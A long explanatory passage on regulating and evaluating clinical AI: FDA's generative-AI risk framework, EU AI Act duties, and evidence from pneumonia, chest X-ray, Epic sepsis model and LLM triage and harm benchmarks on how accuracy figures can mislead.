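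The FDA's discussion paper describes risk along two axes. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for manufacturers, summarises them in detail in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The first axis is what the software does. At the low end it gives information, such as a cardiovascular risk score. At higher levels it directs action, for example by urging someone to seek emergency care, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts alone. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

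Software that only provides information ranks low if it advises putting hydrocortisone on poison ivy, but still ranks high if it advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain. Among programs that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

A maker cannot easily lower its product's position by changing the wording. Law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend". Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive either. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to check the answer.

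FDA then borrows from the way medicine assesses doctors, whom no examination can test on every patient they may meet. The paper suggests non-clinical benchmarking, followed by what it calls clinical confirmation. The maker would test the finished product as it will be used, not just the LLM inside it. FDA lists ten elements for the benchmarks, from which makers would choose according to use and risk:

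| Benchmarking element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Recognition and escalation | Delay in flagging an emergency; too few or too many referrals |
| Staying within scope | Manipulation by users, drift in long conversations, needless refusals |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
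| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, premature conclusions |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, automation bias |
| Robustness | Changes in output when a tester repeats, rewords or reorders the input |
| Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
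| Agentic competence | Planning, recognition of tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps |

For the metformin checker, clinical knowledge, quantitative analysis and robustness would matter most. Agentic competence, the ability of software to plan and carry out several steps by itself, would hardly apply.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

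1. The maker runs the software on past patients' data, with some synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
2. The software runs alongside real care, but clinicians do not see its output. This is shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients and use the software.
4. Clinicians judge the software's output on real cases, with or without knowing its source.
5. A prospective study follows the software in use, sometimes in a randomised trial.

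The first two forms can measure how often the LLM misreads a letter, but not how often a pharmacist accepts the mistake, because no pharmacist sees the output. The earlier estimate for dangerous metformin orders depended on both rates, so a shadow deployment would test only the misreading rate. FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study, and it asks for advice on how large the confirmation studies should be. It proposes no pass marks for the ten elements.

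### Reactions to the paper

FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026, so the full range of positions is not yet known. The most contested question is likely to be whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors the product closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this and plans to file a comment. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a product at one moment, costs money before the company has any revenue, and cannot reveal problems that appear only in use.

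This is partly true, particularly because the company that supplies an LLM may change it after the device maker has finished testing. Innolitics also has an interest in the outcome, because its clients would pay less before launch. Monitoring detects a dangerous error only after patients have been exposed to it. If the error affects one patient in 10,000, a small hospital could use the software for years before anyone noticed. Relying more on monitoring after launch and less on work before it seems easier to defend for software that deals with poison ivy than for software that deals with insulin.

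Lawyers have focused on what the paper omits. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the risk grid does not help developers decide whether their software is a device. The grid also does not show what evidence each risk level requires or how its levels correspond to Classes I, II and III. Covington says formal policy could take months or years. After a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, FDA published an action plan in 2021 and issued important guidance only years later.

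Makers of generative AI products have to use existing regulatory routes. Innolitics reports that FDA cleared one narrow LLM-based product, UpDoc, through a 510(k) in December 2025.

### The EU's AI Act

In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 adds duties on top of the device rules. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's review. Most diagnostic and treatment software therefore falls into this group. Four articles matter most for its design:

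- Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the product's whole life. Makers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand, much as ISO's draft guidance recommends.
- Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy, its limits and the circumstances that may create risks.
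- Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. They must be in a position to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no figures.

Articles 13 and 14 come close to requiring explanations but do not. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to explain its output. If a neural network has no such ability, the maker may still be able to comply by giving users enough other information to interpret its results. For example, a probability of 94% can be interpretable in this sense if it comes with evidence of how well such probabilities match patient outcomes, even though nobody can trace how the network's weights produced it.

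Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by some AI-assisted decisions the right to have the organisation that used the system explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, eligibility for public healthcare services, and risk assessment for health insurance. Ordinary diagnostic software and the metformin checker count as high-risk through device law rather than Annex III, so Article 86 does not cover them.

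None of the four design duties applies to medical devices yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to a National Law Review article of that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even the second date may not apply to medical software. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device regulations and moving them to a different part of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, although the Commission could write similar ones into device law. The proposal would also revise Rule 11. The European Parliament and the Council must adopt the proposal before it becomes law, and they may amend it first. A company designing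 a product now would be unwise to ignore Articles 9 to 15, because the device regulation already requires risk management, clinical evidence and clear instructions.

### Britain and American health records

Great Britain still regulates medical software under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which place much stand-alone software in the lowest class, where makers declare their own compliance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to move more of it into higher classes. In September 2025 the agency launched a national commission on AI in healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. In 2024 the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada published joint transparency principles that call for makers to communicate a model's logic when it is available.

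Since January 2025, a separate American rule has required developers of federally certified electronic health record systems to let users see 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools the developers supply, including the intended use, training data and external test results. The rule can cover software that FDA does not regulate as a device. In December 2025, the federal health-IT office proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital would be wise to write them into its purchasing contracts.

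### Three different things called explanation

Discussions of "explainable AI" in law often mix up documentation of a system, reasons for one output, and a patient's right to an explanation. For the patient with an eGFR of 27, the three would look quite different:

| Demand | What it might contain | Where the law addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of the system, for the hospital | "In tests on 300 letters reporting a low eGFR, the LLM misread two." | AI Act Article 13; the US health-records rule |
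| Reasons for one output, for the pharmacist | "The letter gives an eGFR of 27. The drug's labelling rules out metformin below 30." | FDA's fourth criterion; partly AI Act Article 14 |
| Explanation of a decision, for the patient | "A program flagged your prescription, and the pharmacist cancelled it because of your kidney function." | AI Act Article 86 for listed uses; EU data protection law |

Meeting one of these demands does not meet the others. A model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data and performance, belongs in the first row. FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example. A pharmacist cannot learn from even a good card that the LLM has just read 27 as 72.

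Under EU data protection law, patients can demand meaningful information about the logic behind a decision that has significant effects and is based solely on automated processing. This right is broader than Article 86 in one respect, because it is not limited to listed uses. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that people must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

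This right would not normally cover the metformin decision, because a pharmacist reviews the program's suggestion and makes the decision. But in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. If pharmacists approved whatever the program suggested, a patient might be able to argue that its suggestions were automated decisions too.

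None of these US, EU or British rules requires an interpretable model or a hybrid design. A maker may use an opaque neural network if it can show acceptable performance and give users the required information. A symbolic component can still sometimes provide a legal advantage. FDA's exempt kidney-disease program matches a patient's data to a published guideline, and a rule-based component can display that match exactly. A learned model that produced the same list would need another way to show its basis. The advantage comes from letting the clinician check the recommendation, and it is not evidence that the hybrid makes fewer dangerous errors.

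## Testing predictive and imaging models

Regulators will accept an opaque model if its maker can show that it performs well enough, so how the maker measures performance matters a great deal. For models that output a risk score or mark a finding on an image, the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

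The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. It does not measure whether the model's predicted probabilities are accurate or how many alarms a ward receives. A model can also rank patients well for a reason that would make it dangerous to use.

### Asthma and deaths from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to try on patients.

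Their reason came from another model in the project, which learned if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than others with pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But the project's goal was a model to help decide whom to admit. A model that had learned this pattern might have led hospitals to send asthma patients home, where their risk would have been much higher.

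An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Researchers test a model on patients held back from training, and those patients came from the same hospitals, where people with asthma also got intensive care and survived. The asthma pattern makes predictions for these patients more accurate, so it raises the AUC. The researchers found the pattern only because they could read the rule.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but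 as a single weight that they could change from negative to positive.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more accurate kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death and *β*<sub>0</sub> sets the average risk. Each *f*<sub>j</sub> is a curve for one input, such as age, and each *f*<sub>ij</sub> is a heat map for a pair, such as age and cancer. The model adds these terms, so a doctor can inspect them one at a time. Being under 50 contributes about −0.27 and being 86 contributes about +0.35. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, the first lowers it to about 8% and the second raises it to about 14%. The model's AUC was 0.857, roughly level with the old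 neural network's, so making the model readable sacrificed almost no accuracy on this dataset.

The asthma pattern appeared again, but an expert could remove it by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it. The new model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference presentation on this work, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well, but nobody had noticed because the rule-learning system had produced no rule about chest pain. This supports the original decision to reject the network.

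People can see a bad pattern in a model without knowing what should replace it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) edited a similar model so that asthma patients had average risk, and called the edit conservative because one could argue that their risk should be above average. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a related input and retraining, after which the model would probably show asthma as a danger. Either repair may lower the score on the old test data, because asthma patients in that data survived more often.

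Reading every term also becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, with 3,956 inputs, to predict hospital readmissions. They showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

### X-ray models that recognise the hospital

An image has no list of named inputs to inspect. For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

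The higher figure was due in large part to pneumonia being far more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%). A program could score well by ignoring the lungs and ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH, so if one of each were picked at random, the program would rank them correctly about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same institution, and these ties count half, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this ranking and got 0.861.

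Their networks could easily have used the same shortcut. A network they trained to recognise the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. A heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced an output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

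Scoring each hospital separately is a simple way to expose the shortcut. The network with an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled X-rays scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Zech and colleagues confirmed the cause with an experiment. They built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients at each institution had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same institutions and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same institutions but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

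The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so those figures are imprecise. The labels also differed between institutions, because Mount Sinai's included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The networks are now outdated, but the calculation applies to any image model. A buyer should not rely on a current product's pooled AUC until its maker has reported the AUC for each hospital.

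Testing at other hospitals will not expose every spurious cue. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that learns to detect drains will seem to recognise collapsed lungs at any hospital, but it will miss patients who have not been treated yet. To find this fault, a tester has to score the network separately on patients without drains.

### The first Epic sepsis model

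A similar problem affected one of the most widely used predictive models in American hospitals. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers reported in 2021 that the model's AUC was 0.63 when they tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US health authorities' and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation with 77,000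 patients. The model looked accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had been tested or treated for sepsis, but by then clinicians already suspected sepsis.

The 2021 results also show how a model with seemingly tolerable error rates can produce mostly false alarms. At the alert threshold Michigan used, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospitalisations. For every 1,000 hospitalisations:

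1. 66 patients have sepsis and 934 do not.
2. The model flags 33% of the 66, which is 22 patients, and misses 44.
3. It also flags 17% of the 934, which is 159 patients without sepsis.
4. Of the 181 patients it flags, 22 have sepsis, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 12%.

In general,

$$PPV = \frac{sensitivity \times prevalence}{sensitivity \times prevalence + (1 - specificity)(1 - prevalence)}$$

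Staff would therefore have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be 33% if 20% of patients had sepsis, but 4% if 2% had it. A hospital can learn little from a maker's PPV unless its own sepsis rate is similar to the rate among the patients the maker tested.

The model's negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who had no sepsis, was 95%, only slightly higher than the 93% of all patients who had no sepsis. The alerts also added little to what doctors already did. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

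### The revised model at different hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many small decision trees and which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, although more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The revision had therefore largely fixed the problem of scores that followed clinicians' actions.

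Performance still varied a good deal, even though all four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
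| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This is distribution shift between hospitals. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of the cases. The last row also matters because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Counting those patients as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

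Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system. They ran it silently, as in the shadow deployment that FDA's discussion paper describes. The AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 encounters, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure was higher for much the same reason as in the X-ray study. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Ranking them below the inpatients is easy and raises the AUC, but it doesn't help anyone on a ward. The AUC also varied from 0.85 to 0.94 with the definition of sepsis, for the same model and the same patients.

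Patients change over time too. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its alerts from the first Epic model, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alarms. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new disease may have made the model less accurate, but notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. To check for a decline in accuracy, Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their trial and found none. The trial ran from mid-March to the end of August 2024, so it did not include a winter.

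### Counting alarms as a nurse meets them

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model in silent mode on 31,951 hospitalisations, without local tuning. They first used the common method of keeping one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one.

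They then checked each hourly prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC dropped to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. This test is closer to what a nurse would experience, but it is strict, because an alert twelve hours before onset counts as false even though a doctor might find it useful.

Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for a few hours to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated one, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alarms triggered the silence, which then blocked later alerts that would have been useful. A hospital should therefore test the model together with the silencing rule it plans to use.

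### Calibration and subgroups

If a model's probabilities were all twice as high as they should be, its AUC would not change, but a doctor who relied on them would treat too many patients. Testers can detect this error with a calibration plot, for which they group patients by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with the share who had the event.

A single calibration figure can mislead. Dutta and colleagues report an estimated calibration error of 0.05, meaning that predicted and observed risk differed by about five percentage points on average. That gap is larger than the share of patients who had sepsis, 2.9%. A program that assigned every patient a risk of 2.9% would have almost no calibration error but would be useless. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis, though a busy clinician might assume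 it does.

An average can also conceal poor performance for particular groups. Tuttle and colleagues broke down their results per patient by age, using the same alert threshold for everyone:

| Age | Sepsis cases | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34–69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

The model ranked young patients well but missed almost two-thirds of those with sepsis, because their scores seldom reached the alert threshold. Among patients over 69, it flagged about a third of those without sepsis. Neither problem is apparent from the overall sensitivity of 62%, and comparing only AUCs would not have revealed the missed cases in young patients. In their fairness audit, Wong and colleagues reported AUCs and typical scores for each group. They found no major differences beyond those that followed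 the groups' sepsis rates, but a group could still have low sensitivity at the alert threshold.

The research definition of sepsis in these studies requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis no doctor recognised is labelled as not having had it. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, a model that overlooks the same patients will look accurate.

### Which failures medical knowledge could catch

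Explicit knowledge would have helped most with the pneumonia model. A developer can write down that asthma should not lower the risk of death, then test any model, even a neural network, against that statement by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and seeing how the prediction changes. This test catches only patterns that someone thought to list, and in the 1990s nobody had thought to list chest pain.

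Knowledge of how hospitals work is useful too. An antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects infection, so it is a poor input for an early warning. Wong and colleagues list this input among the likely reasons for the first Epic model's weak results. Simple range checks would also have flagged the pneumonia data, where 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. A zero meant that nobody had measured the heart rate or that staff had assumed it was normal.

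Medical knowledge would have been much less useful for the X-ray network. A rule could make it ignore everything outside the lungs, but most of the image contained traces of the hospital. The right alert threshold for Emory and the model's sensitivity in people under 34 depend on the model and the local patients, so a hospital has to measure them and can't get them from an ontology. A rule could remove some pointless alarms by stopping sepsis alerts for patients already on antibiotics, but it would not help the model find untreated patients with sepsis.

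### What an assessor should ask for

- Results from external sites, with each hospital reported separately at the threshold it would use. Patients who received no score should count as missed if they had the disease.
- Results from a later period than the training data, broken down by week or month and including a winter, with the number of alerts as well as the AUC.
- Sensitivity and specificity for each important subgroup, with the uncertainty. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 92 cases. Only 0.7% of the under-34s in Tuttle and colleagues' study had sepsis, so a hospital would need about 13,000 hospitalisations in that age group.
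- Calibration plots for local patients that also show how many patients fall at each level of risk. Most sepsis scores are very low, so a plot may look good where nearly all the patients are and still be badly wrong near the alert threshold.
- A silent trial in the hospital that plans to use the model, with the live data feed and the planned silencing rule. The assessor should ask for a separate analysis of scores from before clinicians first suspected the disease.

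A silent trial can reveal missing inputs, late laboratory results and an unmanageable number of alerts before they affect care. It cannot show whether patients would benefit. Wong and colleagues studied the revised Epic model in live use, but they did not design their study to measure its effect on deaths or other patient outcomes.

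## Testing language models on clinical tasks

Testers can check a sepsis model by comparing each patient's risk score with what later happened to the patient. An LLM answers in sentences, so testers have to decide how to score what it wrote. When a doctor asks how to treat a patient, for example, the answer may include eight sound suggestions and one dangerous one, and omit an essential blood test.

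### Why free text is hard to score

Few clinical questions have a single right answer, so testers usually write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. Writing rubrics takes a lot of work. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it contains 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) reports that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians.

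Doctors cannot apply that many criteria to every new model, so a second LLM usually does the grading. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, compared their LLM judge with three physicians on 1,410 labels of whether an answer contained a particular action. Agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The physicians agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.78. LLM judges do much worse when they give absolute scores, probably because this is harder than matching an answer to a written list. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites an experiment in which different LLMs agreed at only 0.04 on a similar scale.

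LLMs can also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 100 cases. It may always fail the same ten cases, or it may fail every case one time in ten. A tester who runs each case once will see about 90% either way. If the same ten cases always fail, developers can find them and work on them. If every case fails occasionally, any patient might get a wrong answer, and repeating the test may not reproduce the error.

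Small changes in wording can also change a model's advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report that two people sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Finally, most tests stop after one answer, although people usually talk to a chatbot for longer. *InclusionMed* (2026), which collects and reruns medical benchmarks, found 388 candidates, but only 79 of them involved several rounds of conversation.

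### Omitted actions and harmful advice

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM, a benchmark for harmful recommendations, from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. It has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus ten variants of each case with altered details that should not change the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

For each case, the team compiled a list of possible actions, about 42 on average. At least three board-certified physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scored 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one that scored 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all the raters considered it severe.

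The main score combines two measures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is the share of the model's recommendations that experts rated appropriate, and *R* is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. Both are weighted by the harm at stake: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. If a case requires one action at each level of harm and the model omits only the one weighted 24, *R* is 9/33, or 27%, compared with 67% without weighting.

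Wu and colleagues tested 20 LLMs and four commercial tools for clinicians, mostly in May and June 2026. The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four commercial tools, which search medical literature before answering, had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of these errors. Every model did worse on variants of the cases than on the originals.

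One case shows both kinds of error. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue. In the shortened answers that Wu and colleagues print, GPT-5.5's plan was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. The plan from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, cited her wishes and went ahead with a slower infusion, extra medication and frequent checks of her vital signs. This plan looks careful, and a busy doctor might not notice that it contains no referral.

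These percentages are not rates of injury. The LLM judge often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being reminded. By comparison, a program that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any LLM tested.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of tasks, because errors on variants of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. The 1,100 tasks, in groups of 11, are equivalent to only about 115 to 185 independent cases by the formula for effective sample size given earlier. That is enough to distinguish a poor model from a good one, but too few to show that a severe error is as rare as one in 1,000.

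### Under-triage of emergencies

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and under-triage means underestimating that urgency. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 60 written cases. They presented each case in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department at once.

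ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). News coverage emphasized this figure, which comes from only four cases covering two conditions. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses.

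In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four cases to six leading models from early 2026, twice each, and varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer. The table shows how many of the 12 answers sent the patient to the emergency department. For free answers, it gives two figures where the two LLM judges disagreed.

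| Case | Original exam-style prompt, letter answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, letter answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

All the free-text answers scored as under-triage recommended care soon, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately and going to the emergency department if they were high or the patient could not check them. The judges had to assign this advice a single lettered option, and they chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered two such answers safe.

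The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because they tested the kind of model behind it, not the product itself. Conditional advice also helps only if the patient has a meter and acts on the result. The asthma case without test results remained a problem in every format, although the reviewing doctor doubted that the emergency department was the only acceptable answer.

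A fault in ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, is harder to attribute to scoring. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger.

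Other studies are more favourable. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and no serious adverse events attributed to the tools. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies. The rule-based NHS 111 symptom checker missed one, a sudden form of glaucoma, and referred the patient for a call from a nurse. Five cases are far too few to rank the systems, but the glaucoma case shows that rule-based systems can miss emergencies too.

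### Wrong doses and the newest models

HealthBench Professional is the successor to HealthBench. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, and the best result it published was 0.59 out of 1, for ChatGPT for Clinicians. The paper also warns that a company that sells models has a conflict of interest when it issues the benchmark.

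InclusionMed provides an outside check with models from the second half of 2026. It dropped the original HealthBench because scores no longer separated the models well, and three tests of medical knowledge because scores were close to the maximum. It then ran HealthBench Professional eight times per task and sorted the results by the kind of expertise involved:

| Kind of expertise | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Median of ten leading models |
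|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 47.0 |

Calculation, which would include working out a dose, had the lowest median score of the six categories InclusionMed compared, at 56.3 out of 100. This is a rubric score, so it does not mean that 44% of doses were wrong. All ten models also scored lower on planning treatment than on assessment and diagnosis.

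An LLM can give the wrong dose even when all the text around it is correct. It could correctly explain why MYCIN's gentamicin patient needed a reduced dose and still give the normal 119 mg every eight hours. Someone reading for the general meaning might well miss the error.

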